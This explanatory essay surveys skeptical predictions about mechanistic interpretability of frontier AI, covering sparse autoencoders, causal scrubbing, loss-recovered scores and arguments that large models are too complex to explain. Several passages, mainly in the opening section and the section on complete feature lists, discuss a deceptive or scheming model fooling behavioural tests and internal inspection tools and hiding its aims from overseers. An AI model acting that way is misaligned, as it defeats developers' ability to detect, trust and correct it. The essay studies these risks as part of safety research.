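# Skeptical predictions about mechanistic interpretability of frontier AI models

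## What mechanistic interpretability promised and what its skeptics predict

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Researchers began with image-recognition networks in the 2010s and turned to language models around 2021. Several large AI companies now have teams working on it, as do universities and nonprofits. Much of the interest comes from people who worry about AI safety and want a way to check a model besides observing its behavior. Skeptics, including some of the field's best-known researchers, doubt that this will work for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They make different predictions, some of which could be right even if others are wrong.

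### Why a trained network has no readable source code

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. For each input, it computes numbers called activations using other numbers called weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. For example, an artificial neuron with two inputs might have the weights 2 and −1. If the inputs are 3 and 1, its activation is 2×3 − 1×1 = 5. If the inputs are 1 and 4, the result is −2, but a common type of neuron replaces negative results with zero, so its activation is 0. A frontier model has so many weights that the file holding them runs to terabytes, as Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott note in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025).

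Developers design the training process that produces those weights rather than writing the weights themselves, and in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors from across the field. In ordinary software, a video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there, and another programmer can find the place in the code. Training repeatedly adjusts each weight in whatever direction slightly improves the outputs. It leaves no comments or variable names, and nothing in it rewards a layout that people could read. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes such systems as "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his co-founder Chris Olah.

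A trained network can solve even an easy task in an odd way. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve if the total is over twelve. The network used a Fourier transform, which turns numbers into waves, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect. So researchers cannot just search the weights for the program a human would have written. To reverse engineer a network, they split it into parts, guess what each part does, test the guess, and go back a step when it fails.

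### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

Single neurons are the obvious parts to start with. This worked fairly well in vision models, where researchers found one neuron that responded to cars and others that responded to wheels. A property that activations represent in this way is called a feature. In language models, a few neurons had a clear meaning, but Amodei recalls that the vast majority were an "incoherent pastiche" of many words and concepts.

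The usual explanation is superposition, the representation of more features than there are neurons, so that features overlap. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so that its activations are a point on a plane, and suppose the model has to record three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it concerns cooking and whether it is angry. It can give each feature a direction of its own, 120 degrees from the others:

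- French: (1, 0)
- cooking: (−0.5, 0.87)
- anger: (−0.5, −0.87)

Reading off a feature means multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in the feature's direction and adding the products. For a text that is only French, the readings are 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other features, and treating negatives as zero gives the right answer. For a French recipe, the two directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), and French and cooking each read 0.5 when they should read 1. Overlap therefore reduces accuracy only when features occur together, so the arrangement is worthwhile if each feature is rare. Overlap also explains why one neuron can respond to a mixture of features, as the first neuron in this example does with all three.

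A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing the overlap. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. In symbols, it approximates the activations *x* by

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where *b* is a constant, the *d*'s are the dictionary's directions and the *f*'s say how strongly each one is present. Training pushes x̂ towards *x* while keeping most of the *f*'s at zero. An ideal dictionary for the example above would rewrite (0.5, 0.87) as one unit of French plus one unit of cooking. Whatever the sum fails to reproduce, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error.

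Anthropic used the method to find features as specific as "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating", and found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would make these a small fraction of the total. Some dictionary entries also have no meaning that people can recognise, and *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) still lists this among the field's difficulties.

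A circuit is a set of connected components that, according to researchers, carries out a particular task. When one of Anthropic's models is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a "Dallas" feature, which triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" triggers "Austin". A circuit lets researchers follow the model's steps, which they can't do with only a list of the features present.

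Two simpler tools need no dictionary. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations. For example, a researcher might collect activations from pictures with and without dogs, then fit a weighted sum that is high for the dog pictures. Olah (2023) warns in *Interpretability Dreams* that a probe will still find a "dog detector" in a layer where the network has so far detected only snouts, fur and eyes, because those parts together predict a dog's head so well. The probe shows that the information is available, but not that the model has the concept or uses it.

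A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from a model's activations to change its behaviour. In Anthropic's best-known demonstration, "Golden Gate Claude", the company amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

### The hope

Good behaviour is weak evidence of honesty in a model that might have reason to mislead. Amodei compares behavioural tests for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is plainly unreliable. These tests are black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. A deceptive model that recognises a test can give the same outputs as an honest one.

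The argument for white-box methods, which use a model's weights or activations, is that they might give an assurance that behaviour cannot. To deceive someone, a model has to work out what to say, and it does this in activations that its developers can record in full. The model can choose its words to suit the listener, but its activations seem harder to fake because it also computes with them, so distorting them to fool an inspector might also disrupt its plan. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed a strong form of this argument, that interpretability is the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He now rejects it in Nanda (2025), *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*.

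Olah states the most ambitious version of the promise, which is that interpretability might support safety claims about every possible input, such as that a model will *never* lie. Ordinary testing measures average behaviour. If 10,000 test conversations contain no lie, one can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of lying is below about 3 in 10,000, but only if other conversations resemble the tests and the model treats the tests like any other conversation. Olah suggests that researchers with a complete set of a model's features could enumerate them and so, "in some sense", cover all of its behaviour. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and says it has "a significant chance of not working".

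Amodei's April 2025 essay sets a less ambitious goal and gives dates for it. He wants an "MRI for AI", a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users bypass a model's safeguards. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years, and he says Anthropic's goal is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Neither deadline has passed. He also thinks partial progress is useful, because every advance helps somewhat with diagnosis.

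The "harder to fake" argument assumes that deception leaves something to find at the moment of inspection. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the French AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie quotes Evan Hubinger's reply that a model might behave well under supervision simply because that is a good general strategy for gaining influence, without any plan for a later betrayal. Similarly, a cleaning robot in a factory has no plan for how to act in a jungle. This seems a serious problem for an audit before release. It is less serious for monitoring during use, because when the model does deceive someone, some computation has to produce the deception.

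Segerie also cites the argument that if developers keep training a model until their inspection tool finds nothing wrong, they select for thoughts the tool cannot read as well as for harmless ones. Developers can reduce this selection pressure by keeping the tool out of training, though using it to choose between finished models would bring some of the pressure back. Even if internal processing were impossible to fake, somebody would still have to be able to read it.

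### Three predictions

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Stanford linguist Christopher Potts recommends proceeding "claim by claim" rather than dismissing a whole area. For frontier models, there are three claims to distinguish.

The **infeasibility claim** is the prediction that nobody will completely reverse-engineer a frontier model. Complete reverse engineering means explaining all, or nearly all, of the model's computation in terms people can follow.

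The **reliability claim** is the prediction that interpretability will not detect deception with the confidence that high-stakes use requires. That level of confidence is not precisely defined. Nanda tentatively puts it at a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome, but he is referring to superintelligent systems, which are a harder case than today's models.

The **low-returns claim** is that interpretability will contribute less to safety than other methods would for the same effort. This could be true even if interpretability makes steady progress.

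Infeasibility and reliability are separate questions, because a check on a model could be reliable even if fully understanding the model is infeasible. A deception detector needs only whatever distinguishes deception from honesty inside the model. If that happens to be simple, a probe could find it while most of the network stayed obscure. The reverse inference, from unreliable checks to infeasible understanding, is stronger, since anyone with a complete account of a model ought to be able to find its deceptions. But it can also fail, as in Segerie's example of a system that follows a recipe book. Part of the explanation for the system's behaviour is in the book, so an account of the network alone will leave it out.

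An unreliable tool can still be useful, so the reliability claim does not imply low returns. Suppose a black-box monitor and a white-box monitor each miss 20 of every 100 deceptive acts. Together they miss only 4 if their misses are independent, but if they miss exactly the same acts, they still miss 20 and the second monitor adds nothing. The value of combining them therefore depends largely on whether white-box methods miss different acts from black-box ones. Nanda expects an imperfect signal from interpretability to be useful alongside other methods. Wiblin, introducing a July 2025 interview with him, describes the hope as picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time.

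Interpretability research could still be useful even if fully reverse engineering a model is infeasible. In December 2025, Nanda's team at DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that near-complete reverse engineering still feels "far out of reach", though they could not rule it out. They still work with model internals, but under an approach they call pragmatic interpretability, which judges the work by results on concrete safety tasks rather than by how complete an explanation is. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied the same month in a personal capacity with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He concedes that fully understanding neural networks "might not even be possible", but thinks the potential benefits are large enough to justify trying. He and the DeepMind team both doubt that the full goal is attainable, but they disagree about whether additional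 researchers should pursue it.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott make the infeasibility and low-returns claims about *mechanistic* work, which builds up from neurons and circuits. They favour representation engineering, another white-box method, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. The DeepMind team says that its pragmatic approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability. The two are closer than their titles suggest on using a model's internals without fully explaining them. They differ more over the ambitious work. Hendrycks and Hiscott would scale it down and plan on its failure, while the DeepMind team calls it one bet among several.

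Two earlier skeptics complete the list. Peter Park, a researcher with a background in biology and social science, published his doubts in 2022. Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, began a series of critical posts with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* in February 2023.

| Who | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Park | 2022 | Infeasibility, hedged: a fine-grained account may be intractable in the time available |
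| Casper | February 2023 | Low returns: the research is not very productive and may stay that way |
| Segerie | August 2023 | Reliability and low returns: auditing for deception is out of reach, and other methods are usually better |
| Amodei | April 2025 | Hopeful: reliable diagnosis of even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | May 2025 | Infeasibility and low returns for mechanistic work; in favour of higher-level work on internals |
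| Nanda | May 2025 | Reliability; rejects low returns |
| Google DeepMind team | December 2025 | Infeasibility, hedged; rejects low returns for pragmatic work on internals |
| Gao | December 2025 | Hopeful: full understanding may be impossible but is worth the bet |

The dates are publication dates, and some of the views are older. In a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a writer who is evidently Hendrycks says he deliberately left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems as early as 2021.

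## What would count as understanding a frontier model

The dispute over the infeasibility claim is partly about what "complete" means. Any usable standard has to leave something unexplained, and researchers disagree about how much and how to measure it. Some would rather judge explanations by what people can do with them than score them at all.

### Replacing part of a model with its explanation

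One way to test an explanation of a model's component is to replace the component's output with what the explanation predicts, then measure how much the model's loss increases. For a language model, loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, so lower is better. A loss of 2.0 means the model typically gives the right word a probability of about 14 per cent, and a loss of 2.2 means about 11 per cent.

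The usual score is the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (loss with the component removed − loss with the explanation substituted) ÷ (loss with the component removed − original loss)

Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 12.0 when researchers remove a component, and is 2.2 when they replace that component with their explanation of it. The score is (12.0 − 2.2) ÷ (12.0 − 2.0), or 98 per cent.

This score is high mostly because the starting point is so bad, so it doesn't show near-complete understanding. A program that guessed at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 words would have a loss of about 11.5, so the damaged model in this example is worse than random guessing. If a crude program that looked only at the previous word had a loss of 4.0, it would score 80 per cent by the same formula, leaving only 20 points for everything that separates a good language model from the crude program.

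In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with a dictionary of 16 million entries, then replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The reconstruction avoided 98.2 per cent of the increase in loss caused by setting those activations to zero. But GPT-4's loss still rose to that of a model trained with only 10 per cent of its computing power. The researchers prefer the second measure because zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a very poor explanation can score highly on the first.

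The 10 per cent figure refers to computing power, not to the share of GPT-4's abilities that the autoencoder preserved. Loss falls slowly as developers add computing power, so a model trained with a tenth as much can still do a lot. But the test was lenient because it replaced only one layer and left the rest of GPT-4 intact and unexplained. It also used the exact strength of each dictionary entry, which a person working from a verbal description of the entry would have to predict.

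Even perfect reconstruction of a model's activations would not be enough to show understanding, because a lookup table could achieve it. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reproduce every activation using one entry at a time, while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting". The original model recovers 100 per cent of its own loss, so a high score is evidence of understanding only if the explanation is much simpler than the model.

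*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and Shlegeris, 2023) is a written dialogue that debates how high the score should be. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, take the skeptical side. Greenblatt's rough calculation uses a harder baseline than zeroed activations: a program that uses only the frequencies of words or pairs of words. He estimates that even against this baseline, an explanation that recovers less than 98 per cent reduces GPT-4 to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. An explanation that recovered 90 per cent might then cover only abilities that were never a safety concern. He thinks the score should be about 99 per cent.

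Nanda called this a compelling point but was not convinced that the standard has to be so high. He argued that much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 gets something right and GPT-3.5 gets it wrong, rather than from a slight improvement everywhere. If so, researchers could try to explain those places and ignore average performance. The skeptics answered that it seems very hard to explain a few components that well without also understanding the others.

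Researchers were not close to the bar in any case. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in a comment under the dialogue by Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues that meaningfully sparse circuits do not reach 99 per cent even on pieces of behaviour.

### Causal scrubbing

Loss recovered shows how much of the behaviour survives a substitution, but not whether each part of the model does what the researchers think it does. In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Redwood Research proposed a stricter test that swaps activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

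One of the post's examples is a toy model that receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two answers, and part C is irrelevant. The test then goes as follows:

1. Pick an input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. For each part, find other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. For part A, (8, 0, 4) will do, because its first number is also greater than 3. For part B, the second number has to be greater than 3, as in (1, 9, 2). For part C, any input will do.
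3. Choose among the equivalent inputs at random and swap in the activations they produce. Work back from the output to the input, making every permitted swap at once.
4. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the loss with that of the untouched model.

If part A only checks whether the first number is greater than 3, the swaps don't raise the loss. If it also passes on the number's exact size and later parts use it, the swaps scramble that information and the loss goes up. Redwood prefers swapping to zeroing because the model really produces the swapped-in activations, so any damage is more likely to come from the missing information than from an unfamiliar state.

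Redwood first tried this on a small model that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Redwood already had an explanation involving three attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. Two heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind. The third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. When Redwood specified the workings of the first two heads in detail, the explanation recovered 88 per cent of the model's performance. It recovered 84 per cent with the third specified instead, and 72 per cent with all three. Each added detail permits more swaps, which give the explanation more chances to fail.

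The 72 per cent is also weaker than it sounds, again because of the baseline. Zero on this scale was the model's loss when the researchers shuffled the correct answers at random, which is very high because the model is nearly always confident. The scrubbed model had a loss of 1.22, worse than the 0.57 of a program that ignored the input and gave the same odds every time. The researchers still considered the explanation meaningful, since each mistake adds a lot to the loss of such a confident model.

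The second trial was on induction heads, which many researchers regarded as one of the field's clearest discoveries. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever came after it last time. In a two-layer language model, this simple explanation recovered 35 per cent of the performance. Redwood Research then allowed the head to match three consecutive words, let more information through from the first layer, and made special provision for three other heads. This much more complicated explanation recovered 86 per cent.

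These results helped persuade Redwood to stop. In a later review under the post, Shlegeris wrote that the project's main contribution was its negative results, and that the team gave up interpretability work a few months afterwards. He now thinks very faithful explanations are infeasible for anything but toy models, and that nobody has produced one. In a 2025 comment he said that, as far as he knew, no explanation accounts for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it addresses.

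That range is lower than some published scores, including Redwood's own 72 and 86 per cent. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Nanda cites another exception, an explanation of a head in GPT-2 Small that stops the model from copying earlier words. The explanation recovered 77 per cent in a loose form, but only 30 to 40 per cent in a more specific one. Shlegeris's range therefore looks fair for detailed explanations of real language models but too low as a general rule. A commenter under Redwood's post also reports that the wave-based explanation of the modular addition network held up quite well under causal scrubbing, though that network is tiny and does only one thing.

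A middling score is harder to interpret. A few months after the post, one of the researchers wrote that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the numbers. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95 per cent. A lower score could mean that the explanation was mostly right but missing minor factors, or that it was too incomplete to be useful for safety.

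The test can pass a false explanation or fail a true one. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes cases where a false explanation passes because the swaps help the model on some inputs and hurt it on others, and the effects cancel on average. The test also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. Nanda suspects that some of the lost performance comes from the intervention itself rather than from errors in the explanation, since any swap can put a model into an unusual state. Greenblatt and Shlegeris saw little reason to blame the intervention rather than the explanation. A poor score is therefore some evidence against an explanation, but even a perfect score does not prove it right.

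### A complete list of features

Olah hopes to show that a model will *never* do something, which depends on having a complete list of its features. Explaining selected components might reveal a feature for deception, but it cannot show that the model has none, because one could be among the components left unexplained.

Gaps can come from the labels. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "responds to *stop*" scores high on an earlier automated test because it covers every case in which the feature is active, but it also covers many in which the feature is inactive. The skeptics in the 2023 dialogue have the same worry about a neuron that responds to French text. It may do something inexplicable that happens to come up only in French, and an inspector who read "French" on the list would not look further.

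The list could also describe the wrong things. In a comment under the dialogue by Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq imagines a model that draws animals. Its first half turns the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and length of tail, and its second half draws what those numbers specify. A sparse autoencoder trained on the second half might find entries for "giraffe" and "elephant", because the requests cluster around those animals. But the second half doesn't use the concept of a giraffe. Given the right fifty numbers, it will draw a unicorn, although "unicorn" is not on the list.

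This is a serious objection to checking for absence, since a model might combine harmless variables into something that no entry describes. It is uncertain how far the objection applies to language models. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that a language model does a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time, so a sparse list suits it better than the animal model. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, reported that he and his collaborators had trained autoencoders on a small language model after randomising its weights, and that most of the features had no obvious pattern. The features with clear patterns in the trained model therefore do not come from the text alone, though they could still differ from the variables the model computes with.

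Suppose researchers overcame all this and turned the entire network into a program with understandable variables. One skeptic in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* doubts that even this would rule out scheming, in which a model hides its aims until it can act on them. The program would be huge, and people might understand every line without foreseeing how the lines interact. He thinks interpretability evidence is unlikely to shift his odds against scheming by more than a factor of ten, even if the field does well. A tenfold shift would lower a 10 per cent chance of scheming to about 1 per cent.

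In the same dialogue, Shlegeris and Greenblatt's side suggests a more useful way to think about partial lists, which is to ask how much the evidence favours safety at each level of coverage, since there probably isn't a single threshold. Nanda was pessimistic about exhaustive lists and thought they would need something like 99.9 per cent. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed in the comments that researchers look for a small set of variables that almost entirely determines some other part of the model. Finding such a set would rule out many other influences on that part, even without a full explanation. The finding would still need high precision, and he considers Greenblatt's 99 per cent a reasonable everyday figure.

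### Results on concrete tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team says it would also judge ambitious reverse engineering by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error". The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders by the standard measures, and concluded that it would have learned faster from tasks. Zero error would be wonderful but seemed unrealistic to the team, and it could not say what a lower but non-zero error would make possible.

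A task can test understanding as well as usefulness. One of the team's examples is to find the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively. Another concerns the claim that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. If that is true, removing the direction should make the model comply, which researchers can check. A success would support the claim for that model, but would give no assurance about untested behaviour.

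Leo Gao, who led the work on GPT-4's autoencoder, defends the older standard in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He wants features whose descriptions are accurate enough to replace the real activations, and simple circuits that pass causal scrubbing or a successor to it. He agrees that all the available measures have flaws, but says the field is far from exhausting them. His own team's circuits, from models whose weights are mostly zero, are far simpler than earlier ones, but the team still tests them less strictly than full causal scrubbing would. He also thinks researchers have too little incentive to adopt stricter tests, because the results look no more impressive than the old ones.

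His main argument for understanding is that if nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. He compares relying on such a method to fixing broken software by changing settings until the fault disappears. The most powerful future systems will probably look very different from today's models, so success on today's tasks may not carry over. Knowing why a method works might at least give some warning.

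Methods can also score well on tasks without explaining anything about the model. A researcher might improve the score by finding a direction in the model's activations that suppresses some bad behaviour, without learning what the direction represents. A second language model used to put the first one's activations into words might answer correctly by guessing from context, and it could describe reasoning that the activations do not contain. If funders and reviewers see only the score, they will tend to support such methods over slower work on how the model operates. The slower work also competes with black-box methods, which do not require studying the model's internals.

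The DeepMind team accepts part of this. It warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, would do very well on a benchmark and fail against strategic deception. The team recommends varying the conditions and regularly asking how a method could succeed at a task without achieving the real aim. But it also says that partial understanding is often enough, and for many purposes that is right. Someone fixing a known fault, for example, can check whether the fault has gone. The objection is much stronger for deception by future models, where the real case may differ from every available test and an explanation would be most valuable.

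### Could anyone prove the infeasibility claim wrong?

Researchers can already prove particular explanations wrong. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a mathematical theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. In a talk, *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger says that he doesn't see prediction and control as the core of the field, and that he and his collaborators have a precise idea of when a network carries out an algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise argue that an explanation's fit to a model is well defined and that an explanation must be falsifiable. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests to six published circuits, checking whether each preserves the behaviour, localises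 it and has no unnecessary parts.

The infeasibility claim is harder to test, because it concerns whether anyone will ever produce a good enough explanation, and a simplification can be faithful and still omit most of what matters. The first comment under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* shows that the claim depends heavily on how full understanding is defined. If it means that one person can answer any question about the model, the claim is close to trivially true, because the model contains more detail than a person can hold. Unlimited time for each question does not help much, since being certain of an answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. If reasonably robust answers are enough, the goal is more realistic and the claim could well be false, but the commenter then sees little difference between this goal and the pragmatic approach.

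A falsifiable version of the skeptical prediction would have to set its terms in advance. For example, a skeptic might predict that by 2035 nobody will have replaced every component of a current frontier model with predictions from written explanations and still matched the loss of the previous generation of models. The prediction would need to limit the length of the explanations, since a copy of the weights would otherwise pass, and require that people outside the original team can use them. Comparing the result with the previous generation would avoid the inflated baselines and follow Greenblatt's reasoning about GPT-3.5.

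Gao's nearer goal is an "interpretable GPT-1", a thorough account of a model on the scale of OpenAI's first GPT, from 2018. Achieving it would show that a general language model can pass a strict test, though it would not refute a claim about frontier models. The vagueness of the infeasibility claim makes little practical difference at present because, by Gao's own account, every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures anyone has devised.

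## The argument that large models are too complex to explain

Existing techniques fail the strictest tests of explanation. Better ones might pass, but some skeptics doubt they will because they think a large network's abilities come from complexity that no explanation could remove. The argument has several versions, which don't all support the same prediction.

### Terabytes of weights and a paragraph of explanation

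Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay in AI Frontiers contains a version that starts from size. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. A frontier model's abilities are in its weights, which take up terabytes.
2. An explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp, ideally within short-term memory. That means about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
3. The explanation would therefore be about a billion times smaller than the model.
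4. If so short a text could capture the model's behaviour, developers could probably have made the model itself far smaller.
5. They seem to have needed the large model, so the short explanation probably doesn't exist.

The essay also quotes a 2018 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about recognising pedestrians in images. If there were any simple rules for this, Hinton said, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

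In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) explain why some tasks have simple rules and others don't. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. There is no known short set of rules for playing Go well. Lillicrap and Kording say the rules for Go are heavy-tailed, meaning that however many a player has learned, the rest still matter a lot.

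A hypothetical example shows the difference. If each rule is half as important as the one before, the first ten account for 99.9 per cent of the total importance. Suppose instead that there are a million rules, and that the second is half as important as the first, the third is a third as important as the first, and so on. The first ten then account for only about 20 per cent of the total, and the first 100,000 still leave out 16 per cent.

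Much general knowledge has a long tail of this kind. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, often appear in the hands of clowns and are red in a famous song. None of these facts follows from the others, so a model that can state them all has to store each one.

The tail also matters for safety. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that compressing a model into its main features loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where risks often arise. An explanation of a car's vision system might cover people walking upright in daylight but leave out someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road.

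### Why an explanation need not be short

The second premise looks weakest. An operating system has tens of millions of lines of code, and no engineer holds them all in mind. Engineers use layered documentation to look up the part they need. A longer description can also be clearer than the shortest one. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) mentions Nicod's axiom, a single formula from which all of basic propositional logic follows. This formula is much harder to reason with than a longer set of axioms.

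The compression argument is a good reason not to expect a complete explanation that fits in a paragraph, but few people are promising one. Researchers with the most ambitious goals already expect a long explanation. If a small model contains a billion concepts, as Amodei suggests, a list with ten words for each would be 10 billion words long.

Documentation works for software partly because programmers divide their code into modules. Someone fixing a printer driver can ignore the clock code because the designers limited how one affects the other. Training imposes no such limits. If every part of a network slightly influences every other part, nobody can understand one page of the explanation without reading the rest. So this reply depends on how modular trained networks are, which is a question for experiments.

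The fourth premise is true of explanations that can reproduce the model's behaviour, but not of explanations in general. A reader can learn a lot about a chess program from the sentence "The program looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach and picks the best", though the sentence can't reproduce the program's play. However, the standard Gao prefers requires descriptions accurate enough to replace the real activations. A full set of them would amount to a working model, and couldn't be much smaller than the smallest model with the same abilities.

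File size also overstates how much there is to explain. Engineers can often prune a network by deleting weights that make little difference, or distil it by training a smaller network to imitate the original. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves point out that models often keep most of their behaviour after losing entire layers. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that networks for ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, would not readily compress below about 100,000 parameters. At four bytes each, those parameters take up 400 kilobytes, far closer to a kilobyte than to a terabyte.

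But Lillicrap and Kording say that people could not make sense of these smaller networks either, and could not translate even handwritten-digit recognition networks into a readable form. In another example from *Why We Care About Understanding*, a shorthand writer could likewise shorten the astronomer Tycho Brahe's catalogue of observations without learning anything about where Venus will be next. Pruning and distillation therefore weaken the first premise without showing that people could understand what is left. The ImageNet figure is also old, and concerns a much narrower task than a language model's.

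A more general worry is that most programs have no description much shorter than themselves, as *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) notes. However, training does not choose programs at random. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a network copes with new data only to the extent that it has learned structure in its training data, and that this structure makes a shorter description possible. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn by finding such structure. This is plausible for general skills such as arithmetic, but it helps less with specific facts, such as facts about balloons.

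An explanation could cover a model's general skills and leave out most of the facts it has learned. Lillicrap and Kording propose a similar division for brains, between compact principles and a large amount of incompressible data. Someone can understand how a search engine works without reading every page it has indexed. But an omitted fact might matter for safety. For example, knowing how a model retrieves facts would not reveal that a particular phrase switches off its safeguards.

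Explaining a single property of a model requires less than explaining the whole model, since most of the model may be irrelevant to that property. How much less depends on the accuracy required. In *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), for example, one bound on the complexity of an approximation rises steeply as the permitted error falls. The edge-case objection is therefore still serious for anyone who wants near certainty about deception, but it is not a reason to prefer black-box tests, because they miss rare cases too.

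### Does a full explanation lead to a contradiction?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, turns an idea like Hinton's into a proof by contradiction. If people could write rules that fully describe a large language model, those rules would be equivalent to an expert system. Engineers built programs of this type in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that the rules cannot exist, at least for the abilities that make language models valuable.

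The proof generalizes too quickly from the expert systems people built to every possible set of rules. Those systems contained what specialists could say and engineers had time to write down. Rules extracted from a trained network could be far more numerous and include things that no specialist has put into words. Hinton's remark has a similar limitation. It is good evidence that nobody could find simple rules for recognizing pedestrians by thinking about the problem, but researchers who study a network can examine its weights.

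Cheng also argues that adding more rules would not help, because discrete rules can only approximate a continuous process. Cheng's example is a skilled butcher, who adjusts the angle of the wrist to the gap between the bones, the depth of the blade and the force of the last cut, and each of these depends on the others. Rules may only approximate what a butcher does, but a language model runs on a digital computer, so a finite list of discrete steps reproduces it exactly. The difficulty is that people can't understand the list. Cheng accepts that partial and approximate explanations are valuable for safety, so even if the proof worked, it would support only the infeasibility claim.

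### Systems that nobody can predict without running them

Peter Park's 2022 essay, *The limited upside of interpretability*, argues that studying an advanced AI's circuits may take too long to be useful for predicting its behavior, though it might eventually succeed. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years from now without working through every day in between, but some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the fastest way to find out what they will do is to run them. Park thinks this is true of ecosystems, and probably of an advanced AI acting in a complicated environment. He has more hope for simple precautions, such as limiting the actions available to the AI.

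The usual examples of irreducible systems are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 is one of the 256 possible rules. Under it, a cell becomes 0 if all three values are the same or if only the left-hand one is 1, and otherwise becomes 1. A single 1 in a row of zeros grows to 11, then 111, 1101 and 11111. The patterns soon become complicated, and the automaton is irreducible because, with the right starting row, it can carry out any computation that a computer can.

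Yet the paragraph above fully explains how rule 110 works, so a system can be irreducible and still have a mechanism that anyone can understand. Neural networks present nearly the opposite problem, since developers can easily run one on a given input but don't understand how it gets the answer.

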